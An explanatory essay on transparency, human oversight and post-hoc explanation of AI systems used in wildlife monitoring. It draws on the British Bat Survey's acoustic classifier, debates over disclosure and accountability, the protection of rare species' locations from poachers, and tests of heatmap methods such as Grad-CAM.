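# Transparency and human oversight of AI systems that treat living beings as data

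## How living things become data and data become decisions

Conservation charities, public agencies and researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify animals in photographs and sound recordings, map habitats from satellite images and help choose which areas to protect. Most of these systems rely on machine learning. To build a program that recognises bats, for example, developers collect thousands of examples that people have labelled, rather than writing rules. A training procedure then adjusts the program until its answers match the labels.

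Transparency means that a given person can get the information they need to understand, check or contest such a system and the decisions people make with it. Human oversight means that someone is assigned to monitor the system and step in to reduce the risk of harm. The British Bat Survey is a useful case for examining both because its organisers have described most of its steps in public. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026) present it as an example of responsible practice in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*. One of them works for the charity that runs the survey, so their account is partly an insider's.

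### From a July night to a government indicator

The Bat Conservation Trust, a British charity, launched the survey in 2024 with money from the Joint Nature Conservation Committee (JNCC), which advises the UK government on nature. The trust divides Great Britain by region and land cover and randomly selects one-kilometre squares within each division. A volunteer picks one of these squares, asks the landowner for permission and puts out an AudioMoth, a small and fairly cheap sound recorder, as close as possible to a point that the trust suggests. The recorder runs for two periods of five nights in July. Volunteers may not substitute a site of their own, a rule that Davies, in *British Bat Survey*, attributes to scientific integrity. People like to survey places where they already expect bats, and trends measured only in such places could be misleading.

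The Bat Conservation Trust chooses which squares to survey, but volunteers and landowners determine which ones produce recordings, and many don't. According to the trust's *National Bat Monitoring Programme Annual Report 2024* (2025), 79 volunteers activated 89 sites in the first year, and recordings came back from 40. Squares with no willing volunteer, or with an owner who refuses, contribute no data, and they may well differ from the rest in ways that matter to bats.

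An AudioMoth picks up whatever makes a noise near it, including people. Researchers use the term *human bycatch* for images or recordings of people that wildlife devices capture. Bats call mostly above the range of human hearing, so the trust can filter by frequency. Ammar and colleagues say this reduces the capture of speech. The trust also decides whether to use the filter, and someone walking past has no say in that decision and probably does not know the recorder is there.

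The recordings then go through the trust's Sound Classification System, which picks out the bat calls and identifies the species. It works on spectrograms, pictures of sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A pipistrelle's call appears as a long sweep through the frequencies followed by a flatter stretch. Specialists can read these pictures by eye, but slowly. In the Bat Conservation Trust's *AI and audio-identification of bats* (2023), research manager Lia Gilmour estimated that a person would need a decade to analyse one year's data, which took the software months.

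The system is built around BatDetect2, a *classifier*, which is a model that assigns an input to one of several categories. In this case, it assigns a call to a species. It draws a box around each call on the spectrogram, so that a reviewer can see which sound produced which answer, and gives each answer a number called a *confidence score*. One diagram in Ammar and colleagues shows a call labelled as common pipistrelle at 75%. This score means that three in four such calls really are common pipistrelles only if someone has *calibrated* the scores by comparing them with checked identifications and adjusting them to match how often the answers are correct.

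A score starts to have consequences at the *threshold*, the value above which the system accepts an output, passes it to a reviewer or acts on it. With a threshold of 50%, the pipistrelle call above counts as a detection. With a threshold of 80% it drops out. Wherever the threshold sits, some mistakes remain:

- A *false positive* reports something that is not there, as when the classifier labels a noctule's call as a serotine in a square without serotines.
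- A *false negative* misses something that is there, as when a barbastelle (a rare woodland bat) flies past the recorder and no barbastelle enters the data.

Two ratios describe how often this happens. *Precision* is the share of reported detections that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real occurrences that the system reports:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

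Here $TP$ is the number of correct detections, $FP$ the number of false positives and $FN$ the number of false negatives. Suppose a season's recordings contain 100 barbastelle calls, and the classifier reports 120, of which 90 are right. Precision is 90/120, or 75%, and recall is 90/100, or 90%. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision. Precision is much easier to measure than recall, because a reviewer can check the 120 reports, whereas finding the ten missed calls means searching the audio that the classifier didn't flag.

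The survey's thresholds favour recall (which Ammar and colleagues call "sensitivity"), and experts then remove the false positives. This is reasonable where a check takes only a few minutes and missing a rare species would be worse. But the experts depend on the thresholds, because they never review calls that score below them.

Mac Aodha, Martínez Balvanera and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a General Approach for Bat Echolocation Detection and Classification*, tested the BatDetect2 classifier on recordings of 17 UK species and reported a mean average precision of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for an older method that measures features of each call. Average precision summarises how precision changes as the threshold falls and recall rises, and the mean is taken across species. A score of 0.88 therefore does not mean that 88% of identifications are right, and it could hide a poor result for one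 difficult species. The trust also keeps collecting calls to retrain its classifier, so the published figure may not describe the version now in use.

On the *BatDetect2* page of PyPI, the public library from which programmers install the software, the developers ask for "great care" with any biodiversity assessment and strongly recommend first testing the tool on recordings of known species. Their latest release has an updated default model that can give slightly different results, even though it was trained on the same data. Ammar and colleagues describe the tool as peer-reviewed, though the developers still direct readers to the 2022 preprint.

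After classification, the trust keeps only some of the audio. This saves a great deal of space, since the survey records ten nights of ultrasound at every site, and Ammar and colleagues list it among the survey's savings. But once the trust has deleted a recording, nobody can run a better classifier on it or settle a dispute about it.

Staff then look at the spectrograms of the more unusual or difficult species and leave the common ones largely to the software. In a similar survey, the Bat Conservation Trust's *Forestry England Passive Acoustic Bat Survey*, reviewers verify every record except those of the common pipistrelle, the soprano pipistrelle and the *Myotis* group, a set of species with similar calls. Verified calls go back into training, so a reviewer's judgement, right or wrong, has some influence on the next version of the model.

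The process produces a report for the volunteer and a set of species records, which the trust shares through national and international databases under the FAIR principles (findable, accessible, interoperable, reusable). These records reduce ten nights of sound to names, places and dates. Other researchers can put them into a *species distribution model*, which uses records of a species and environmental conditions to predict where it can live. For example, given barbastelle records and maps of woodland and temperature, the model might mark an unsurveyed valley as suitable. It may also underrate a region that volunteers rarely visit, and the model's map alone would not show why.

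The last two steps in Ammar and colleagues' diagram of the survey, national population trends and then policy, are for now mostly planned. JNCC's *Official statistic on bat population trends* (2026) draws on four older surveys, in which volunteers count bats along walked routes, beside waterways, at summer roosts and in winter hibernation sites. It does not use the British Bat Survey. The older surveys provide trends for 11 of the UK's 17 breeding species but too little data on several of the rarest, including the barbastelle. The trust designed the new survey partly to cover more species.

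To turn the existing bat counts into a trend, statisticians fit a generalised additive model, in effect a flexible curve through the yearly figures. They allow for the weather, the make of bat detector and the volunteer's skill, because each of these can change a count while the number of bats stays the same. For AI-based counts, they should arguably also allow for changes in the version of the classifier. If an update raised recall from 70% to 80%, detections of a stable population would go up by about 14%, other things being equal. That is more than the five-year change in nine of the ten trends that JNCC gives for Great Britain, and someone who did not know about the update could mistake it for a recovery.

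*Population trends for UK bat species* (2026) describes how the official trends contribute to the UK and England biodiversity indicators, the biodiversity strategies of the UK's countries and the report to EUROBATS, the European agreement on bat conservation. Governments and their agencies decide how to respond to the trends. According to Ammar and colleagues, detections from the British Bat Survey are not used as evidence for enforcement, so one misidentified pipistrelle has little effect on anyone. The main concern is errors that go in the same direction year after year.

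### Animals, ecosystems and people as subjects

A bat can avoid a noisy machine or abandon a roost, but it cannot discover or contest a classifier's mistake about what it is. A species can do even less, since it has no behaviour apart from that of its members. If false positives make a declining species look common, the decline continues until somebody compares the figures with other evidence. An error can also matter for an individual while barely affecting the figures for its species. Ten missed calls may hardly change the estimate of a national trend, yet any of the missed bats could have needed protection where it was flying.

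Errors are even harder to detect in data about ecosystems, because people draw ecosystems' boundaries and decide what counts as good condition. If a satellite model wrongly maps a wood as healthy, the only evidence from the wood itself is how it continues to change. Its insects may decline, and later its bats, but these changes are slow and have many possible causes. JNCC has this problem with its bat data. Fewer species show significant increases over the last five years than over the long term, and the statisticians cannot yet tell whether this reflects a natural cycle or some new pressure.

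Human communities can notice a mistake, explain it, refuse further access to their land and go to court, but this depends on their knowing that the system exists and on somebody having a duty to answer them. Ammar and colleagues point out that Indigenous peoples and local communities, especially in the Global South, often supply the biodiversity data that developers use to train AI but keep little control over it. Gonzalez, August and colleagues (2026), in *From data to decisions*, ask monitoring programmes to obtain free, prior and informed consent before anyone puts out a sensor, which means that a community agrees without coercion and may refuse. They also ask programmes to recognise that some people will not want to publish the location of a sacred site. In the bat survey, the landowner has roughly this sort of veto, but the neighbours have none.

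### Records, alerts, rankings and physical actions

The bat survey produces records, the mildest kind of output. Records can be checked extensively, as they were for a current dataset from the same charity, the Forestry Commission and Bat Conservation Trust's *National Woodland Bat Survey* (2026), published in September. Reviewers confirmed each species at each site by eye. They also checked a sample of calls from across the range of confidence scores and corrected the activity figures for the error rate they found. The published locations are deliberately imprecise. A curator can still amend a wrong record if someone has kept the sound recording.

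Alerts leave less time for expert review, because an alert that waits a week is of little use. *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, published by Reynolds, Beery and colleagues in early 2025, describes Skylight, a service that identifies illegal and unreported fishing from satellite data in near real time. A false positive can put a lawful crew under suspicion, and a false negative lets an illegal boat keep fishing.

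A ranking steers money and legal protection towards some places or species and away from others. Reynolds and colleagues give the example of CAPTAIN, a platform that takes first steps towards helping policymakers identify the best areas to protect. Errors in a ranking are hard to detect because there is no equivalent of a spectrogram for checking whether one valley matters more than another. The ranking depends partly on what its makers chose to count. People who live near a low-ranked valley may never learn that it was ranked.

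When a system controls physical equipment, there may be no pause between data and decision. Some wind farms use systems that detect bats by sound and slow or stop the turbines while the bats are active. A false positive reduces electricity output, but a missed detection can lead to a bat's death, which correcting the database later can't undo.

The order is rough, and a false record in a ranking could do more harm than a turbine that stops unnecessarily. The harm from each kind of mistake varies by use, so a threshold that suits a database may be wrong for a patrol boat. Ammar and colleagues therefore advise developers to set performance thresholds in advance, ideally with the people who will use the results, and to keep the threshold for detecting something separate from the threshold for acting on it.

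Access to these choices is uneven even in a fairly open project. Anyone can download and run BatDetect2, but its training recordings have not been released, though the developers say they will be "soon". Volunteers get reports on their own sites. The trust's staff can overrule a label, and JNCC can keep a weak trend out of the official statistics. A passer-by whose voice got through the filter can do neither, and neither can the bats being recorded. Two useful questions about any output of such a system are who can see how it was produced and who can change the decisions based on it.

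## What transparency means and who needs it

Seeing how an AI system produced an output does not by itself let someone change the decision that followed, and people use the word "transparency" for most of the steps between the two. An imaginary case helps separate these meanings. A wildlife agency puts cameras in a valley where farmers keep sheep. A classifier sorts the photographs, and when its confidence score for "wolf" is above the threshold, a ranger gets an alert and may shoot the animal. One evening the ranger shoots a farmer's dog.

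- *Disclosure* means publishing information about a system. The agency could publish the model's name, training data and overall accuracy and still not know which version processed the photograph of the dog, because nobody kept a record.
- *Traceability* means that someone can follow one output back to the input, model version and settings behind it. With good logs, the agency could establish that version 3 gave the photograph a wolf score of 81% when the threshold was 80%. The logs would not reveal how the model got from the pixels to 81%.
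- *Interpretability* means that a person can follow the model's workings directly. If the agency used a short list of rules about shoulder height and tail position, its staff could check every step, while the farmer might still hear only the word "wolf".
- *Explanation* means giving someone an account of a particular output, whether in words or as a heatmap over the photograph. A letter could inform the farmer that the dog's height and grey coat raised the score. It would not help anyone work out whether the system makes this mistake with one dog in a thousand or one in five.
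- *Audit access* means that an outsider can test the system and inspect its records. An auditor might run the classifier on 500 photographs of local dogs and find that it labels 60 of them as wolves. The farmer could read the auditor's report and still have nobody to complain to.
- The *ability to contest a decision* means that an affected person can challenge it before someone who has the authority to change it or put it right.

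The farmer could contest the shooting with only a photograph of the dog in its collar, without understanding the classifier. So a project can offer the last before it achieves the first five.

In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) borrow a distinction from earlier research on government. Transparency is *nominal* when an organisation only releases information, and *effective* when the people concerned can understand and use it. If the agency sent the farmer ten years of camera logs, that would be nominal transparency, and the farmer could easily miss the one line that matters. They call transparency meaningful when it is technically feasible, connects to people's lives and gives them some way to act. They write about city services such as parking fines and welfare, but the farmer is in much the same position.

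### Where opacity comes from

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm works. The philosopher John Danaher summarises them in *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) and considers a remedy for each.

The first reason is secrecy. Operators may want to protect a valuable product or keep people from learning how to game the system. Danaher thinks this should be the easiest kind of opacity to address, because people created it and can undo it by changing secrecy laws. Where full openness would do damage, they can appoint auditors, roughly as governments do for medicines.

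Another reason is lack of expertise, since most people couldn't read the code even if every company published it. Danaher suggests teaching programming in schools and, following Burrell, training specialist journalists to explain the code to the public.

Scale and complexity are the hardest obstacles to transparency. A machine learning system may adjust itself over billions of examples with thousands of properties each, and the resulting procedure may not resemble any reasoning a person would recognise. Neither new laws nor better schools would help much. Danaher thinks the only solution is to redesign the system, which is difficult once people depend on it.

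BatDetect2, the classifier in the British Bat Survey, is partly opaque in three ways. Its training recordings are not public. A volunteer who downloads the software probably can't read the code. An experienced programmer can read it but won't find a rule in it for telling a noctule from a serotine. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. Releasing the recordings, for example, would not help a volunteer who can't program.

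In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) looks only at the opacity that skilled people face even with full access to a system. She divides what they might know about the system into three parts.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Machine learning involves two algorithms, a training algorithm and the learned algorithm it produces. BatDetect2's developers know the training algorithm because they chose it, but that doesn't mean they know the learned one. Creel points out that someone with the input and all the network's internal numbers could trace its response step by step and still not know why it classified an image correctly or how much each part contributed.

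*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Making code public helps but does not guarantee this knowledge. Creel describes CLASS and CAMB, two popular cosmology software packages that scientists used to implement the same model. When a team compared the packages' results, it found coding errors that cosmologists had not noticed. Ecologists could similarly run two bat classifiers on the same recordings and investigate every disagreement.

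*Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened in one particular run of a program, including the hardware and data it used. In Creel's example, cosmic rays corrupt a balloon-borne telescope's data in flight. Bat surveys can also go wrong in a single run. A recorder that samples sound 192,000 times a second can't properly capture anything above half that rate, or 96 kilohertz, and lesser horseshoe bats call at about 110 kilohertz. If a volunteer chose that setting, the species could disappear from the site's results even though the model and the code worked as intended. The recorder's settings for that night would be enough to find the problem.

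Creel argues that each of these can exist without the others. For a disputed wildlife record, run transparency is arguably the best place to start, since it takes little effort and often resolves the dispute without anyone having to understand the network.

### What different people need

The people around the wolf cameras need different things, and some of these have little to do with how the model works.

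| Person | What they need to know | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger | How likely this alert is to be wrong, in this valley and season | The photograph, a calibrated score, the threshold and the local share of false alerts |
| Regulator | Whether the system is good enough for the decisions that depend on it, and who answers for them | A history of model versions, separate thresholds for detecting and acting, error rates by species and region, a named person in charge |
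| Taxonomist | Which animals the training data covered, and who labelled them | A list of species and sources, sample labels, a table of which species the model confuses, the original photographs |
| Resident | What the cameras record, who receives it and how to object | A plain notice before the cameras go up, a contact, a way to see and challenge records that affect them |
| Outside auditor | Whether the agency's claims are true | Permission to run the model on new test data, the training data, full logs and a sample of what the system discarded |

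Error rates by species and region matter because an overall figure can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of 9,900 photographs of common animals and on 40% of 100 photographs of a rare one. Its overall accuracy is 98.4%, but that figure doesn't help someone responsible for the rare animal. Ammar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for different species, habitats, regions and affected communities, and warning explicitly when someone uses a model outside the conditions in which its developers validated it.

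Discarded data is easier to overlook. Some field devices run a classifier on board and transmit only what it flags, which saves battery and bandwidth. Physicists face a similar problem at the Large Hadron Collider. Creel describes how its sorting system keeps only about 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second. Some physicists were alarmed by a proposal to give this job to an algorithm whose choices nobody could reconstruct. For field devices, Ammar and colleagues ask for minimum logs, rules on how long to keep data, and documentation of what the device discarded.

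An auditor can't tell from a log entry what was in a deleted photograph, so the agency should also keep a random sample of the rejects to estimate how many were rejected wrongly. If a camera network rejects 100,000 photographs and an auditor finds 5 wolves in a random sample of 500, the best estimate is that the system missed about 1,000 photographs of wolves. With so few wolves in the sample, the true number could plausibly be between about 300 and 2,300.

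The British Bat Survey does only moderately well against the auditor's row of the table. Ammar and colleagues describe its workflows as "transparent and reproducible", and its annual reports document methods and updates. But an outsider can't repeat the training or reclassify deleted audio, so "well documented" would be a fairer description than "reproducible".

Residents mostly need information that technical documents leave out. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite research on public algorithms that found it unclear why an agency wanted the system, who owned the data under its contracts, and how it planned to check the results. Gonzalez and colleagues want monitoring programmes to specify, before collecting any data, how they will use and share it and what secondary uses they expect. This would be part of an auditable "chain of evidence" from the ethical principles and the field observation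 to the final report. Programmes could do this with very few resources, whether or not a law requires it.

### Does disclosure lead to accountability?

Much of the enthusiasm for transparency rests on a short argument:

1. Disclosure permits scrutiny.
2. Scrutiny produces accountability.
3. So disclosure produces accountability.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first is about possible scrutiny and the second is about actual scrutiny. An agency can publish an error table that nobody opens. For the conclusion to follow, we have to add that somebody with enough time and skill will carry out the scrutiny.

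Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and the media, have made some of the best-known objections to the transparency ideal, several of which bear on the first premise. As Murray-Rust and colleagues summarise the case, the ideal wrongly equates seeing with knowing, assumes that a system will stay the same while people examine it, and leaves out the fact that the viewers are themselves subject to power. A bat classifier that its developers keep retraining, for example, changes while people examine it. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) draws on the same critics to warn that information without understanding can create a false sense of control. Organisations can also use disclosure to shift the burden of checking onto users, or to hide what they don't want found.

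Supporters of transparency can reply that these are arguments for better disclosure. An agency can publish version histories written for the people who will read them, and pay for independent help. A farmer doesn't have to understand the logs if a farmers' union employs someone who does. I think this reply answers the objection that people can see records without understanding them, but supporters who make it also concede that releasing documents is only a first step.

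*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) breaks accountability into three parts: someone who provides information, a forum that evaluates it, and consequences that follow from the evaluation. When only the developers use the information, they provide it, evaluate it and decide the consequences, so in effect they answer to themselves. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which supports transparency, accepts that organisations often keep their bad practices unless the public or a government pressures them. Publishing information can even relieve that pressure. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) uses the term "transparency washing" for initiatives that distract from real questions about corporate power.

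*SoK* (2023), a survey of technologies that keep public logs, reports the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's view that there is little evidence that transparency is an effective way to hold anyone to account. It also notes that open-source software is not necessarily more secure than closed software, because somebody still has to find each bug and have the resources to fix it. However, the survey says that in countries without effective regulation, disclosure can help people get around corrupt official audits. Public satellite maps of forest clearance might be useful in this way where a ministry chooses not to investigate.

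*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* takes the common position that transparency is necessary for accountability but not enough for it. Somebody outside the organisation must have the information, but not everybody needs it. Medicines regulators, for example, can hold a company to account using files that the public never sees. The information must reach a person who can both assess it and make the organisation respond.

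Another objection is that scrutiny can make good work worse. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher Nguyen argues that experts notice things they can't fully explain to outsiders, and that they may stop using this understanding if they must justify every decision in public terms. A specialist who recognises a bat call from long experience might instead use a cruder rule that looks better in a report. Nguyen also admits that unobserved experts can cheat or follow their own biases.

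An agency can assess how reliably a specialist identifies species fairly well by testing the specialist on recordings of known species and publishing the score, without demanding a reason for each answer. This doesn't work for a judgement such as which valley deserves protection, because there is no set of correct answers to test against.

### Withholding the locations of rare species

Some information can be used to do harm, however well an agency presents it. In *Challenges for Transparency*, Weller (2017) reviews settings in which more openness can reduce privacy, fairness or trust, and argues that we should ask which kind of transparency helps whom. The hardest case in conservation is the exact location of a rare animal or plant, because scientists need it to check records and poachers can use it to find their target.

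Scheele and Lindenmayer (2017) say in *Scientists are accidentally helping poachers drive rare species to extinction* that poachers search scientific papers for the locations and habits of new species. They give the example of the Chinese cave gecko, which was traded illegally soon after scientists first described it in the early 2000s. When the two ecologists typed its name into Google, the search box suggested "for sale", and the price was US$150 with delivery. In coverage of their work, Inverse reported that poachers had targeted 20 newly described reptiles, and Big Think wrote that poaching rose within months of online publication.

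The timing makes it likely that publication helped, but it doesn't show how much the coordinates contributed. A paper that describes a new gecko also alerts collectors to it, and a description of its habitat may be enough for someone who knows the region to find it. To judge how risky publication is, we would also need to compare the twenty with the number of reptiles described over the same period that nobody poached.

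In *Do not publish*, a *Science* essay, Lindenmayer and Scheele (2017) use cases like these to argue for withholding location details. Until recently, they say, much of this information was available only in specialised journals in university libraries. Digital platforms and open-access publishing then made it available to anyone, but biologists kept publishing as before. They accept that open data makes studies easier to repeat and helps researchers collaborate, but they want biologists to weigh these benefits against the growing harm. They would restrict habitat descriptions as well as coordinates, which partly answers the worry that coordinates are not the main problem.

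One reply is that rarity alone is a poor reason for hiding a species' location. The conservation biologist Mark Burgman, in a news story that Serpent Research (2017) reposted, said that poaching pressure is acute for species that collectors want, such as orchids, birds, amphibians and reptiles. A rare moss that nobody would buy gains little from secrecy, and secrecy may even harm it if a developer builds on its only site because the planning office had no record of it.

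Restricting location data to stop poachers also shuts out some conservationists, at least until someone arranges access for them. In *obscured coordinates* (2022), staff of FNAI, a Florida inventory of natural areas, told people who record wildlife that hidden coordinates made some records "much less useful" for conservation. They had to ask observers to change a setting so that staff could see the true locations.

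### How much iNaturalist hides

FNAI's request concerned iNaturalist, a platform where people upload photographs of living things and help one another identify them. The platform has three location settings. "Open" coordinates are public, and "private" coordinates are not shown. For "obscured" coordinates, iNaturalist displays a random point inside a 0.2-by-0.2-degree rectangle that contains the true location. Its help pages still gave this rule in September 2026.

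The size of the rectangle depends on latitude. A degree of latitude is about 111.2 kilometres everywhere, so the rectangle is always about 22.2 kilometres from north to south. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so its width shrinks with the cosine of the latitude $\varphi$:

$$A(\varphi) \approx (0.2 \times 111.2)^2 \cos\varphi \approx 495\cos\varphi \ \text{km}^2$$

This gives 495 square kilometres at the equator, about 391 in San Francisco, 308 in London and 247 at 60 degrees north. These agree with the platform's round figures of 500 for the equator and, on an older iNaturalist page, 400 for San Francisco. An orchid in Shetland therefore gets about half as much protection as one in Ecuador, for no ecological reason.

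A poacher may have to search a much smaller area. If an orchid grows only on chalk grassland, and chalk grassland covers 2% of a rectangle near London, the poacher would have to search only about 6 square kilometres. Anyone with a good habitat map can narrow the search this way.

iNaturalist applies the obscured setting automatically to some species. The older page tied this to conservation status. The current rule covers species that disclosure itself would endanger, for example through poaching or disturbance, which fits Burgman's point better. According to iNaturalist's *What is geoprivacy?*, users flag species for discussion, and curators and conservation organisations try to reach a consensus. If they can't, the platform's staff and its partner organisations decide.

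GBIF, the international database that gathers species records from museums, agencies and platforms such as iNaturalist, largely leaves decisions about blurring or withholding locations to whoever supplies the data. It can't reveal coordinates it never received, but one careless supplier can undo the precautions of the others. If iNaturalist blurs an orchid's location and a museum publishes the exact site, the blurring no longer protects the orchid.

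Users have found other weaknesses. In *Sensitive species data*, a discussion from 2018, one user doubted that blurring was good enough for plants, which don't move. Other records by the same observer can help someone reconstruct the route the observer walked. A contributor to *obscure location of orchids and other plants at risk*, from 2017, said that weak protection kept knowledgeable people off the site and led others to enter false dates or places. iNaturalist may have closed some of these gaps since. False entries are worse than blurred ones because they lack the label that marks a blurred record. Anyone who trains a species distribution model on an entry with a false location will treat the wrong place as suitable habitat.

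### Could AI recover a hidden location?

A program that estimates where someone took a photograph doesn't have to search the whole world here, because iNaturalist has already narrowed the location to one rectangle. An estimate accurate to 25 kilometres would add almost nothing. The danger is a program that can match a skyline, a gate or a rock face to other images from the same area. A wide shot of a hillside may show many such features, while a close-up of a flower shows few. Researchers could measure the risk by giving the program photographs whose coordinates they know, along with the rectangle for each, and counting how many it places within 100 metres of the true location. Until someone does this for the species that collectors want, removing backgrounds from public copies is a sensible precaution, although a taxonomist may need the background to judge the habitat.

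Models can also reveal locations, depending on their training data. A classifier trained only on photographs and species names has no coordinates to reveal, but a species distribution model fitted to exact records is riskier. If a plant grows at one known site, someone could request predictions for every small square in the region and look for the highest value, which may well be at the site. Fitting the model to blurred points would protect the plant but could link it to the wrong soil or altitude. A better compromise is to fit the model to the exact records and publish only a coarse map. The exact records, and probably the model itself, then have to stay private, although an outside auditor would want to see both.

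### What restricted access can solve

Ammar and colleagues argue that accountability requires meaningful audit access, even without full public disclosure. For rare species, this would mean letting a few trusted people see the exact coordinates and run the model, then publishing their findings without the locations. An auditor could report, for instance, that a model misses 30% of known orchid sites in one county and 5% in another. iNaturalist already has a simpler form of restricted access. In *Obscuring sensitive species data*, the owners of one wildlife project encouraged contributors to obscure sensitive records and told them that project staff would still receive the exact coordinates for management decisions.

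I think sharing coordinates only under conditions, such as a log of every record opened, resolves most of the conflict between checking a model and protecting a species. Poachers and auditors want the same coordinates, but only auditors have a reason to accept the conditions.

Confidential auditing does less for people affected by a decision. An agency can tell a landowner in confidence that it refused a building permit because of a protected orchid, but it can't so easily tell the neighbours, who may suspect that the orchid doesn't exist. They would have to trust an auditor they probably didn't choose, and some communities will not want any outsider to see the location of a sacred place. Auditing also fails if the agency can ignore the findings. An auditor who discovers that the model misses 30% of orchid sites needs some way to stop the agency from using it to approve the next road.

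## Explaining why a model gave its answer

An auditor who finds that a model misses 30% of orchid sites still doesn't know why. The reason matters because a model that fails on shaded sites needs different training data from one that fails on small plants. The auditor could read the reason from an interpretable model, but most image classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal numbers. People therefore use *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate method produces after the model has answered. For photographs, these are often heatmaps, which colour the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered most.

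### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most popular heatmap methods. The method works on convolutional neural networks, which pass a photograph through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a *feature map*, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever a certain pattern occurs. One filter might respond to pointed ears and another to grass, though nobody chooses these patterns in advance.

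Suppose the classifier behind the wolf cameras labels a photograph "wolf". Grad-CAM then makes its heatmap in five steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record the raw score for "wolf".
2. For every cell of every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how fast the wolf score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients across each map. This gives the map a single weight, which is high if its pattern generally counts towards "wolf".
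4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and replace any negative totals with zero.
5. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the photograph and colour it.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$ (wolf), $A_{ij}^k$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, $Z$ is the number of cells in a map, $\alpha_k^c$ is the map's weight and $L^c$ is the heatmap. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues include it because negative cells probably belong to another class, such as a dog in the same picture.

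The heatmap's grid is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks used. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell spans 16 pixels, so a distant wolf could fit inside one cell, and the heatmap couldn't separate its ears from its tail.

The averaging in step 3 causes a more serious problem. For example, a feature map that responds to rough grey texture might have only two cells, one on the wolf and one on a boulder, each with the value 4. The later layers of the network use only the wolf's cell, so its gradient is 1 and the boulder's is 0. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a value of 2. The heatmap then highlights the boulder as strongly as the wolf, even though the boulder had no effect on the score.

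In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) fix this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient, which gives 4 for the wolf and 0 for the boulder. They prove that their method, HiResCAM, highlights only locations that raised the score if only one layer follows the last feature maps. If the network averages each feature map before that layer, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap. An ecologist therefore needs to know what follows the last feature maps before deciding how much to rely on Grad-CAM.

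### Testing a model by changing the photograph

Grad-CAM calculates importance from the network's internal numbers. A *perturbation test* is more like an experiment. The tester changes part of the photograph, runs the model again and measures the change in score:

$$\Delta = s(\text{original}) - s(\text{edited})$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a wolf a score of 0.81 for "wolf". If the score drops to 0.05 when a tester covers the animal, the classifier relied on the animal. If it only drops to 0.75, the classifier was mostly using something else, perhaps the snowy slope behind most of the wolves in its training data. The tester can also paste the same wolf onto a green pasture. A large drop in the score would again suggest that the background mattered.

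Whatever replaces the animal in the picture can affect the result. A network trained on ordinary photographs has never processed one with a black rectangle in the middle, so the score might fall just because the picture is strange. Covering an equally large patch of empty ground is a useful control. Testers can also use an image generator to fill the gap with realistic ground, a technique called inpainting.

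LIME, another common method, automates this kind of test. It divides the photograph into patches, hides many different combinations of them and records the score each time. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the score based on which patches were visible, and displays the weights as a heatmap. Unlike Grad-CAM, LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so an outside auditor can use it on a system whose owner won't release the network.

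### When a convincing heatmap is wrong

*Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (Bent, Houliston and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is *plausible* if it looks reasonable to a person, ideally an expert, and *faithful* if it reflects the information the model actually used. A heatmap that highlights a whale's back is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model was responding to the white water around the whale.

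The faithfulness of a heatmap is usually hard to check because nobody knows what the correct one would look like. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, avoided this problem by building a network that could not use the bottom 24% of a picture. They permanently set the relevant connections to zero and trained the rest as usual. The network still put the right answer among its top five 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a version without this restriction.

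They then made 200 test pictures, each with two animals of the same species, one in the usable part and one in the blocked part. A faithful heatmap would leave the animal in the blocked part dark. On a scale from 0 (none of the heatmap's strength fell in the blocked part) to 100 (all of it did), Grad-CAM averaged about 22 and another method, EigenCAM, averaged over 50. An ecologist would probably find these heatmaps convincing, since they highlight a real animal of the right species.

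HiResCAM scored 0, but it also left 61% of the picture blank, including a large area that the network could use. So a heatmap can wrongly omit a region as well as wrongly include one.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used a different check: they replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, and made the heatmaps again. Since this destroys what the network has learned, a useful heatmap should change a great deal. Grad-CAM's heatmaps did, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change. These resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network. Judging heatmaps by eye can mislead people because outlines of animals look like good explanations.

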